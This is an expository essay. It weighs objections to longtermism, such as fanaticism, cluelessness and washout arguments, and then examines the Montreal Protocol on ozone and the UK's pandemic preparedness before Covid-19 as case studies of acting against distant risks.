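When Tarsney then gives only a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will ever settle the stars, the research is still worth about 158 units. Adding small chances that settlers travel faster, or that each star supports vast numbers of simulated minds, raises the figure to more than ten billion. He concludes that longtermism still holds despite fading influence if the right choice is always the one with the highest expected value.

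The 158 units come almost entirely from the case in which the million dollars prevents extinction (a chance of 2 × 10^-14), people settle the stars (one in a thousand), and civilisation becomes extremely stable (one in a thousand). The chance of all three is 2 × 10^-20, which is smaller than the chance of winning a national lottery twice in a row. A donor who follows the calculation gives up an almost certain benefit to some of the world's poorest people for that chance.

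Many philosophers think expected value gives bad advice in such cases, and they call following that advice fanaticism. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger offers to return tomorrow with an enormous reward if the victim hands over his wallet today. However unlikely the victim thinks it is that the mugger will keep his word, the mugger can promise a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

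Ignoring chances below some limit would protect the victim, but it could also stop people from preventing a disaster together. If ten million people each have a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing one, and each ignores that chance, nobody acts, even though together they might well have succeeded. It is also hard to say where the limit should be. Tarsney has proposed a rule for when people may ignore small chances, and thinks that the choice between research and cash is close to the borderline.

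Considering donors collectively can raise p, but not the other two chances. If many donors fund the research, their combined effect on survival could be large. But the chance that civilisation will be extremely stable a million years from now remains one in a thousand however many people give. A donor can therefore be willing to join a large effort with a reasonable chance of success and still consistently refuse to bet on civilisation settling the galaxy.

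### Cluelessness

In Tarsney's model, the research at least makes survival more likely. A deeper objection is that people may not even know whether their actions do good or harm in the long run, a problem philosophers call cluelessness.

James Lenman made the problem well known in 2000 with the story of a bandit in Germany around 100 BC. The bandit spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and everybody is in a similar position. Delaying a stranger by a minute can change when a couple meets or conceives a child, and so which child is born. After enough generations, nearly everyone alive may be someone who would not have existed without the delay. Lenman concluded that if the rightness of an action depends on all its consequences, people almost never know whether they are acting rightly.

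A common reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than someone who would stop one. In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for what she called simple cluelessness, where the possible good and bad effects mirror each other. In what she called complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Mosquito nets, for instance, save children from malaria, but they also affect the future population. Parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them, and a larger or smaller population may help or harm a country's economy. These reasons don't mirror each other, so nobody can assume that the effects cancel out.

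Andreas Mogensen (2021) explored what follows if people in this position should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose malaria nets save 100 lives now, and their later effects range from 1,000 lives lost to 1,000 saved, depending on which reasonable probabilities one uses. The total then ranges from 900 lives lost to 1,100 saved. Under one rule for such cases, a donor must prefer one option to another only if it does better by every reasonable set of probabilities. The nets don't meet this condition when compared with almost any other charity. Mogensen concluded that a donor who cares about all effects equally may not be required to prefer malaria nets to a charity that grants the wishes of sick children in rich countries.

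Cluelessness threatens every attempt to judge an action by its total effects, so it also weakens the case for helping people now. To justify buying bed nets, a donor has to either set aside the effects that are too unclear to judge and decide on the rest, or stop maximising expected value and look for a choice that does acceptably well across many futures. Setting aside the unclear effects also removes most of the reasons for longtermism.

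Work against extinction also faces complex cluelessness. Research on dangerous pathogens might lead to a vaccine, but it might also cause a laboratory leak or teach someone how to make a weapon. Since spending a million dollars may raise the chance of survival by only 2 × 10^-14, an equally small chance of causing the disaster would cancel the benefit. Greaves and MacAskill also discuss conscious unawareness, in which people know that they have overlooked some important possibilities but not which ones. A single overlooked possibility could mean that the work lowers the chance of survival.

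### Effects a billion years from now

Schwitzgebel develops the objection in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* with three arguments for giving no weight to effects more than a billion years away.

Schwitzgebel objects that if the universe lasts forever, each action may have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones, so the total is infinity minus infinity, which has no definite value. Even a 0.1% chance that the universe is like this makes the expected value undefined. But the same argument would make the value of a mosquito net undefined, so the problem isn't specific to longtermism. Everyone who adds up consequences needs a cut-off or a new rule. The objection is a stronger challenge to longtermists who ignore the infinite future because nobody can predict it, since they have to explain why unpredictability doesn't also justify ignoring the future from a much earlier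 point.

His second argument is that nobody knows which actions are good for the world in a billion years. To show how easily one can argue for anything, he imagines a nuclear war that has a 5% chance of destroying humanity but teaches the survivors to be careful. Without the war, the risk of extinction is 2% a century. After the war, it is 1.9%. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is then

0.98^100 ≈ 13.3% without the war,

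0.95 × 0.981^100 ≈ 14.0% with it.

Schwitzgebel thinks this story is no worse supported than the longtermists' own, and that people believe whichever one appeals to them. He does not recommend nuclear war, and the story's case for it is more sensitive to the numbers than he suggests. If the lesson lowered the risk only to 1.95% a century, the war would no longer help.

Schwitzgebel also needs more than the claim that such matters are very uncertain. If preventing a nuclear war is even slightly more likely to be good than bad for the distant future, say 50.1% against 49.9%, the enormous stakes turn this small difference into a large expected benefit. He accepts this, so he argues that people should either treat the chances as exactly balanced or not use expected value for such questions. An exact balance would be a strange coincidence. Not using expected value is easier to defend, because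 a difference of 0.2 percentage points would mean little when nobody can justify the estimate to within ten points.

Schwitzgebel's third argument applies even if we know whether an action's effects would be good or bad. For an action today to matter in a billion years, a long chain of events has to hold. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking in each century, the chance that it lasts for ten million centuries is less than one in 10^1,000,000. Schwitzgebel then makes the more generous assumption that humanity has a 1% chance of becoming very safe after 10,000 years, with only a 1% risk per million years from then on. If that happens, the chance that the chain lasts a billion years is still only 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, which must then be multiplied by the initial 1%.

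This argument is convincing about what happens after a billion years, but it leaves out everything before then. A risk of 1% per million years is an r of about 10^-8, far below Tarsney's threshold for a future among the stars. Multiplying by Schwitzgebel's 1% still leaves the research worth billions of times as much as the cash. If humanity stays on Earth, the research would be worth about 4 units at the same r, and the 1% reduces that to 0.04, less than the cash. So a longtermist who gives some weight to settling the stars can accept the argument about a billion years without weakening their own case much.

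Schwitzgebel thinks the future becomes too unclear to guide decisions somewhere between a thousand and a billion years from now, but does not say more precisely when. He is happy for people to think about the next thousand years, and he supports much of what longtermists want to do about nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

### Chappell's reply

Chappell (2022), in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, had replied to an earlier essay in which Schwitzgebel made similar arguments about a timescale of a million years, including that humanity could not last that long at a 1% risk per century. Chappell answered that the risk need not continue. Humanity could spread to many star systems, so that no single disaster would reach everyone, or a powerful and benevolent AI system could stop people from doing great harm. In the discussion that followed, Schwitzgebel allowed that a 1% chance of lasting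 safety might be reasonable, though he later had second thoughts. A 1% chance would reduce the longtermist's expected value by a factor of only 100.

Chappell finds the story about nuclear war far-fetched because the survivors might never rebuild, and because even two years of Covid-19 did not persuade governments to invest seriously in preventing the next pandemic. More generally, he thinks people should presume that wealth, knowledge and good institutions improve the long-term future unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He compares doubting this to refusing to save a drowning child because the child might grow up to be another Hitler.

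Schwitzgebel replied that the specific reason already exists. Humanity is probably in more danger of extinction in the 21st century than it was in the 17th, because it has more knowledge and power. Chappell accepted this as an objection to particular technologies, but not to progress in general.

Schwitzgebel makes the stronger argument about general progress, because his example is an ordinary consequence of it. Chappell's presumption is more plausible for narrowly protective work, such as finding asteroids earlier, which makes humanity safer and gives very few people a new way to do harm.

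Chappell also writes persuasively about how much the future matters. He imagines people burning all the world's fossil fuels and living in luxury for two centuries, while everyone afterwards lives on a badly damaged planet. Nearly everyone would think this wrong, and Schwitzgebel agrees that it is. But it doesn't follow that distant generations should count exactly as much as living people. Most parents care more about their own children than about strangers, and would still refuse to ruin strangers' lives.

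### How many decisions does it affect?

Longtermism may be right about some decisions but wrong about most. Thorstad (2021) asks in *The scope of longtermism* how often an option's long-term effects are large enough to outweigh its short-term effects. He identifies three things that reduce the number of such cases. As possible effects get larger, their probability may fall faster than their size grows. Possible good and bad effects may cancel out. People may also not know about the options that would help the far future most, so the best option they can choose is one that helps people now.

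A city council choosing a bus route faces both cancelling effects and ignorance. The route will affect who meets whom, and therefore who lives in the year 3000, but the council has no reason to expect one route to lead to a better distant future than another. Some detail of the route might matter a great deal to that future, but the council has no way to identify it, so it should choose the route that gets people to work.

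In a talk with the same title, Thorstad said that longtermism probably does hold for a philanthropist who is free to support any cause. Tracking asteroids is a good candidate for such support because astronomers can predict impacts and know how much of the sky they have searched. Few other efforts so clearly connect what people do now to a lasting difference.

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter for a 2025 Oxford collection, Greaves and Tarsney accept that the usual arguments do not establish everything that many longtermists believe. The arguments support spending more on a few neglected risks today. They do not show that the far future should determine nearly every decision, or that it would still come first after people had spent much more on those risks. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about whether the narrower or the broader version is right. The narrower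 version claims considerably less, but it still applies to some of the largest decisions that governments make.

### Extinction as a danger to people alive now

Extinction this century would kill everyone now alive, so the case for preventing it does not have to rely on the distant future. A case based on present lives avoids the objection that our influence fades over time, because the benefit comes within a lifetime. It also does not depend on whether people settle other star systems or whether the world will be better in a billion years.

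The table uses three values of the remaining quantity, p, for $1 million of spending, all of which Tarsney gives or derives from other people's estimates. It assumes that the whole reduction in risk comes while today's eight billion people are alive.

| Value of p | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^-14 (Tarsney's deliberately low figure) | 0.00016 | about $6 billion |
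| 8 × 10^-10 (a high estimate for work on biological risks) | 6.4 | about $160,000 |
| 10^-7 (Todd's estimate) | 800 | $1,250 |

Vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, which is less than the cost in the first two estimates and more than in the third. But governments of rich countries often pay far more than $160,000 to prevent a death, by making roads safer, for example. They could therefore have good reason to fund the work even if it is not the best use of a charity's money. Because the lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of five million, the calculation alone cannot justify the work.

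Cluelessness is also still a problem, but a smaller one. A government protecting its citizens can reasonably ignore who will be born in a thousand years, but it still has to ask whether a particular laboratory makes a pandemic this century more or less likely. Tiny probabilities matter less too, because a government can consider the programme as a whole. If spending $100 billion did lower the risk by one percentage point, the programme would be an ordinary safety measure on a very large scale.

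Longtermists and people who care only about the living would still disagree about how much to spend. Suppose that once the best projects are funded, another $1 million lowers the risk by only 10^-12. Preventing one expected death among people now alive would then cost $125 million, and most governments would stop. A longtermist might continue, because the same money also protects all later generations.

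They would also disagree about which disasters to prevent. For people now alive, a war that kills 99% of humanity is almost as bad as one that kills everybody, but a longtermist could consider extinction far worse because the survivors' descendants might rebuild and humanity might last for millions of years. A remote shelter that kept a few thousand people alive would therefore be a poor way to protect people alive today, but it could be among the best investments for someone who counts the distant future and trusts the survivors to recover.

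## The ozone treaty: acting before the science was settled

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits chemicals that destroy ozone, a form of oxygen that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere. Most of the harm its negotiators feared was decades away. Governments signed it while scientists were still arguing about how much ozone would disappear, and before anyone had shown a clear loss outside Antarctica. The treaty is therefore a good test of whether people can make a distant catastrophe less likely without a reliable forecast of it.

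### How CFCs destroy ozone

Manufacturers liked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they don't burn, aren't poisonous and hardly react with anything. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what this stability implied.

1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere, where most of the ozone is.
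2. Ultraviolet light there splits the CFC molecule and frees a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
4. A stray oxygen atom then strips that oxygen from the chlorine, which can react with more ozone (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

One chlorine atom can go through this cycle many thousands of times before another reaction binds it. The most common CFCs last roughly 50 to 100 years, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them.

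This prediction came from laboratory chemistry. Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone, though it had probably begun. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* reports simulations in which ozone in the upper stratosphere declined between 1950 and 1964, with a trend about eleven times the size of natural variation.

### Forecasts that rose and fell

The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if companies kept releasing CFCs at about the rate of the 1970s.

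| Year of report | Expected loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed because chemists kept finding new reactions and remeasuring the speed of known ones. Anyone following the estimates in 1984 could reasonably have concluded that the danger was shrinking. By then the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had banned CFCs in most spray cans, where substitutes were cheap, but most other countries had done much less. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but not to any cuts in CFCs.

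Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted anything like it. The models covered reactions between gases, whereas the ozone hole forms because of reactions on cloud particles. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, explains that winds circling Antarctica trap air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. During the winter, chlorine compounds that are otherwise harmless to ozone react on these clouds, and spring sunlight then frees the chlorine, which destroys ozone.

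In 1987 scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or unusual weather had caused the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates never discussed the hole and relied on the global models instead. Research aircraft flew into the hole that September and collected strong evidence that chlorine was the cause, but scientists did not announce this evidence until two weeks after the treaty was signed.

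The delegates did agree on the direction of change. At a meeting in Würzburg that April, modellers had run the same emission scenarios through their different models, and all of them showed mounting losses if CFC use kept growing. A government could see that waiting would add to a stock of chemicals that nobody could remove, even without knowing whether the loss would be 3% or 16%. Still, every delegate knew about the ozone hole, and it very likely made them more willing to sign.

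### Why the first limits were too weak

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty in September 1987. They agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to freeze their use of three halons, chemicals in fire extinguishers that release bromine, which destroys ozone more efficiently than chlorine. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply.

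Halving the use of CFCs was not enough because they accumulate in the air. Suppose the air holds 100 units of a CFC, 1% of it breaks down each year, and companies release five units a year. The stock grows by four units in the first year. If companies release half as much, it still grows by 1.5 units in the first year and keeps growing towards 250 units. To stop the growth at once, they would have to cut releases by 80%. These proportions are close to those for CFC-12, a common refrigerant, in the late 1980s.

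### A treaty that its members could tighten

The negotiators expected to revise the limits and wrote a way to do so into the treaty. Expert panels have to review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Member countries can then tighten the limits on any listed chemical, by a two-thirds vote if they can't all agree, and the new limits bind everyone without further ratification. Adding a chemical to the list takes longer, because each country has to ratify the change. The treaty was in this sense an early adaptive plan, because it fixed the first steps and let later ones depend on what people learned.

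Trade rules gave countries a reason to join the treaty. Members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out and kept making them would lose most of its customers, and a country that made none would lose its suppliers. But China and India were unwilling to join without financial help, and in 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, which uses money from richer countries to cover poorer countries' extra costs.

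| Agreement | CFC limit for richer countries | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s | Freeze on halons |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 | Two chlorinated solvents; the Multilateral Fund |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 | HCFCs (temporary CFC substitutes) and the pesticide methyl bromide |
| Kigali, 2016 | Already zero | HFCs (later substitutes) |

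Governments had much better evidence by the time they met in London. In March 1988 a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the northern mid-latitudes, and within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. So governments acted before the science was settled only in the weak first version of the treaty, which mainly helped by giving them rules they could tighten when the evidence improved.

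The Kigali Amendment deals with a problem that the treaty helped cause. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 their use was growing by 10–15% a year as they replaced the older chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Richer countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and most poorer ones by 80% by 2045. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023. The secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, expects the cuts to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

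### The world without the treaty

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of the ozone present in 1980 is gone by 2020, and 67% by 2065. During the 2050s, the air high above the tropics becomes cold enough for the kind of cloud chemistry that destroys ozone over Antarctica, and ozone in the lower stratosphere there falls almost to zero within about five years. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitude summer, and people in Washington would burn in about five minutes.

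CFCs are also greenhouse gases. Without the treaty, they would have added an estimated 1.7°C of warming by 2100, according to the earth science magazine Eos. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021), the source of that estimate, also found that stronger ultraviolet light would have damaged plants, which would then have absorbed less carbon dioxide. That might have added another 0.5 to 1.0°C. Nobody had modelled this link between ozone and plants before, so it played no part in the 1987 decision.

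All these projections assume that production would have grown 3% a year, reaching ten times its 1987 level by 2065, and that nobody would have reacted even when a short walk in the sun caused a burn. These assumptions are extreme, because governments would surely have acted at some point after the hole appeared. The treaty's real effect is the difference between acting in 1987 and acting some years later, which is smaller and much harder to estimate. Even a short delay would have mattered, though. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013.

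### When the ozone layer will recover

The official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continued (World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) contains the executive summary of the next assessment and lists the full report for the end of 2026. In November, NOAA and NASA scientists said that the ozone layer was still on track to recover later this century.

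A single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery, and the hole's average size decades ahead is easier to forecast than its size next spring. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, and reports that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached in 2000.

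Future emissions are less certain. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) point out that the exemption was based on the expectation that only 0.5% would leak and that use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports from their study that use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% leaks. Leakage is therefore about 19 times what it would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% leaked.

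Reimann and colleagues estimate that this could delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. The length of the delay is more useful than the date, which is hard to compare with the official date of 2040 and probably refers to chlorine and bromine levels rather than to ozone itself.

Members can close the exemption, but they can correct such errors only if somebody keeps looking for them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising although production had supposedly ended. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down. Finding such emissions may become harder. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the recovery. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the treaty's members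 discussed new monitoring stations in November 2026 but couldn't agree on the arrangements.

### What it cost and who paid

A 1997 study for Canada's environment ministry put the worldwide cost of the phase-out at $235 billion between 1987 and 2060, or about $3 billion a year, roughly 0.01% of the world economy at the time. The study estimated that the phase-out would bring benefits worth $459 billion to fisheries, farms and materials such as plastics, and prevent about 330,000 deaths from skin cancer. If preventing those deaths were the only benefit, each one prevented would cost about $700,000, which is within the range that rich countries pay to prevent a death by making roads safer.

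Companies and consumers in rich countries paid most of this cost by replacing equipment and buying more expensive chemicals. Their governments also pay for the Multilateral Fund, which will have $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new contributions. Some patients paid more when the United States banned CFC asthma inhalers at the end of 2008, and the replacements were still under patent. Anupam Jena and colleagues found that privately insured patients' average payment per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban. Inhalers had used only a small share of the world's CFCs, so the ban raised these patients' costs with little benefit to the ozone layer.

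### Was it an easy case?

Critics of comparing ozone depletion with other dangers say that the ozone layer was unusually easy to protect. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes were within reach. Chemists could test the physical mechanism, and the skin cancers would affect people already alive. The United States even stood to gain by acting alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that joining the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, and that the same cuts would still bring about $1.4 trillion in benefits if no other country made any.

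Much of this was less clear at the start. Producers had scaled back their research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years, but only if there was a market for them, which regulation would have to create. Some of the best replacements required no new chemicals. Many electronics companies that had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC switched to water or found ways to make boards that needed no cleaning. This fits Simon's view that people find substitutes they could not have named in advance, although here the pressure came from a treaty rather than prices. The politics were uncertain too. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it has.

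Hindsight makes the ozone case look easier than it was, but the critics are right that few other dangers resemble it. Carbon dioxide comes from nearly every part of the economy, so no small group of companies can replace it. Scientists could also measure ozone loss while most of the layer was still there, and governments could see within a few years that their first limits were too weak. A treaty designed to be revised is much less useful against a disaster that comes without warning.

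The world got its warning partly by luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed similar compounds with bromine instead of chlorine. He thought the world would then have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

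## Pandemic planning before Covid-19: a foreseen danger and the wrong plan

Pandemics give less warning than ozone loss did, but they happen often enough for planners to expect them. Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first report of the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry, lists seven respiratory pandemics that began between 1889 and 2019. That is about one every 20 years, so a government could estimate the chance of a new one at roughly 5% a year without knowing anything about the next virus.

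The British government expected a pandemic. Influenza had been at the top of its risk register for about a decade, and in October 2019 an international ranking placed the UK second in the world for preparedness. By June 2023 Covid-19 had contributed to more than 225,000 deaths in the UK. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

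### Two scenarios with nothing between them

British planners described each danger through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event. For infectious disease they had only two. The table shows how many UK deaths they assumed in each.

| Year of assessment | Pandemic influenza | Any other new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
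| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The small figures came from SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. The health department used SARS as its worst case even though the government's expert committee had said that another outbreak of that size was likely and that it could not estimate the chance of a larger one.

The two columns also rest on opposite assumptions about the response. The influenza figures are for a virus that nobody slows down, whereas the 2019 figure for other diseases is for an outbreak that contact tracing brings under control. This difference explains much of the gap between 820,000 deaths and 200.

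Influenza was a sensible first guess because it had caused five of the six pandemics before Covid-19. The other, in 1889, may have been caused by a coronavirus. Even on this short record, the chance that the next pandemic would not be influenza was up to one in six. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the risk assessments, told the inquiry that her staff could not realistically have worked through many pandemic scenarios. That is a fair reason not to prepare dozens, but adding just one, for a new virus that spreads as widely as influenza, would have filled the gap.

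### A plan for coping with deaths

The UK's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of the sick would die. For 67 million people, that gives

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

The strategy said that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, so it told services to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths within 15 weeks. It did not discuss suppression, which means reducing contact between people until infections fall.

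These assumptions determined what the government bought. By 2013 it had spent £424 million on Tamiflu, an influenza drug that does nothing against coronaviruses. Its stockpile of protective equipment was also meant for influenza. The National Audit Office later found that the stockpile held no gowns, although advisers had recommended in June 2019 that the government buy them. The health department's most senior official told the inquiry that the country as a whole never ran out of protective equipment, but that some places ran short.

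Capacity for testing and contact tracing stayed small because planners expected to need it only for diseases like SARS. Public Health England, the agency responsible, prepared for a few hundred cases and made no plans to expand laboratory capacity in an emergency. England's four specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds between them. Risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly mentioned a national plan for SARS, but when Hallett asked for the plan, the government could not produce it.

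Some scientists dispute that the choice of virus was the main mistake. In comments on the report, collected by the Science Media Centre, the statistician Thomas House said that the claim "we prepared for flu not COVID" made little sense to him. Another scientist wrote that the plans were just as unfit for influenza, because they ignored the possibility of holding back infections until a vaccine was ready.

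Hallett's own table supports them. It lists widespread infection without symptoms for influenza pandemics and Covid-19, but not for SARS. The SARS plan relied on finding people who were visibly ill, so a larger version of it would have missed many of those spreading Covid-19. The belief that nobody could slow a pandemic probably did more harm than the focus on influenza. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry the same thing, though he had already been responsible for the strategy for 18 months when the virus appeared.

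### What the exercises found

In February 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus that kills about a third of the people known to have caught it. In the exercise, called Alice, the outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled MERS the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a briefing on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned these actions to anyone, and it did not finish the South Korean briefing or the work on quarantine.

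In the much larger Exercise Cygnus that October, more than 950 people from government, the health service and prisons spent three days responding to an imagined influenza pandemic that was causing 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. The organisers concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They drew 22 lessons, including that hospitals and care homes could not expand quickly enough and that officials relied on memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of the written plans.

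Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic, when the virus had already spread widely, so nobody practised stopping it. Only eight of England's 42 or so local emergency groups took part. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, didn't get the report until 2020, after another organisation had gone to court for it.

In February 2017 a committee chaired by the prime minister asked for work on several kinds of pandemic and on more radical ways to limit transmission. Neither appeared in the work plan officials drew up two months later. In June 2020, after the first wave of Covid-19 had peaked, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The finished work included a draft emergency law and part of the planning for large numbers of deaths.

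### How preparedness decays

The committee never met again. The board it had set up to improve readiness did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, because staff were preparing for the UK possibly leaving the European Union without a deal. The board's work was already going to miss its 2018 deadline, so these preparations were not the only cause of the delay. Two ministers told the inquiry that the no-deal work had also helped, because it brought in about 15,000 extra staff and taught officials how medical supplies reached the country.

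Preparedness decays because pandemics are rare, while urgent problems arrive every week. If the chance of a pandemic starting is 5% each year, an official who spends three years in a job has only a 14% chance of seeing one begin, and a decade has a 60% chance of passing without one. By then the stockpiled drugs have expired and most of the people who remember the last exercise have moved on. A mild pandemic can make matters worse. Hallett thinks the 2009 pandemic, which officially killed 457 people in the UK, gave the government false confidence.

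The neglected work looks cheap next to the at least £376 billion that the government will have spent because of Covid-19. If a pandemic that expensive comes once a century, its expected cost is £3.76 billion a year, so measures that cut the cost by 5% would be worth £188 million a year, before counting any lives saved. But nobody has shown how much a given amount of preparation would have saved, and some of the UK's spending on preparation, such as the £424 million for Tamiflu, did not help against Covid-19.

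### Did the gaps only look obvious afterwards?

Officials receive warnings about floods, blackouts and cyberattacks as well as pandemics, and they can't act on all of them. After any disaster, somebody can find a memo that predicted it. Several witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejects this description but agrees with two of her expert witnesses that nobody could expect the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown virus on this scale.

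Evidence from before 2020 answers part of the objection. In June 2003, after the first British case of SARS, a government exercise identified contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, border checks, spare hospital capacity and care homes as important. The same items recurred in exercises over the next 13 years. Because these were the government's own findings about what to fix first, they are stronger evidence than a single memo. In 2013 the chief scientific adviser also told the prime minister that the risk assessment did too little to encourage prevention.

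South Korea shows that a government could have acted on such findings. After its MERS outbreak, it built extra isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. By late 2023 it had reported about 36,000 Covid-19 deaths among 52 million people, a death rate roughly a fifth of the UK's, although the two countries count deaths differently. South Korea's planners had no better forecast than Britain's, but their recent experience of an outbreak made the danger harder to ignore.

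Hindsight is a bigger problem when we ask whether the same measures would have worked in the UK. Geneticists later linked the first British wave to more than a thousand separate introductions of the virus, enough to strain even a good contact-tracing system. Hindsight also makes lockdowns seem more foreseeable than they were. George Osborne, a former finance minister, said that as far as he knew, no western treasury had planned for telling a whole population to stay at home for months.

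### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

The ranking that placed the UK second was the Global Health Security Index. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, compiled it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They scored 195 countries out of 100 on measures such as laboratories, disease surveillance and hospitals. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK scored 77.9. South Korea was ninth, and New Zealand, which later had very few Covid-19 deaths, was 35th. The average was 40.2, and the compilers warned that no country was fully prepared.

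Enoch Abbey and colleagues reported in 2020 that the scores did not predict how well rich countries were coping. A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) found no meaningful link between the index and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died, even after allowing for age. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

Such comparisons depend on how countries count deaths. In August 2020 the UK removed more than 5,000 deaths from its official total by counting only people who had died within 28 days of a positive test. Worldwide, governments had reported about 7 million deaths by March 2024, whereas estimates of excess deaths (those above the number expected in normal times) are around 22 million. Countries with few laboratories and poor death records miss the most deaths and also tend to have low preparedness scores, so reported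 figures make low-scoring countries look safer than they were.

Age distorts the comparison in the same direction. Suppose that a virus kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else, and that it infects the whole population of two countries. In the country where 20% of people are over 65, it kills

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 1.08%.

In the country where 4% of people are over 65, the virus kills about 0.3%. The older country's death rate is more than three times as high, even though neither country did anything better than the other. Rich countries have older populations and higher preparedness scores, so good preparation can appear to cause deaths.

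Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems. They divided each country's estimated excess deaths by the number it would have had if each age group had died at the same rate as in a reference country. By this measure, countries with higher scores did better. The result disappeared when they used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Several members of the team had worked on the index.

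The scores may therefore have had some value that did not show up in the early comparisons, but the evidence is weak. A country's score also depends on what resources it has, and is a poor guide to whether its leaders will use them in time. Hallett makes a similar point about the UK, which was prepared only to carry out its 2011 strategy.

### Planning by capability

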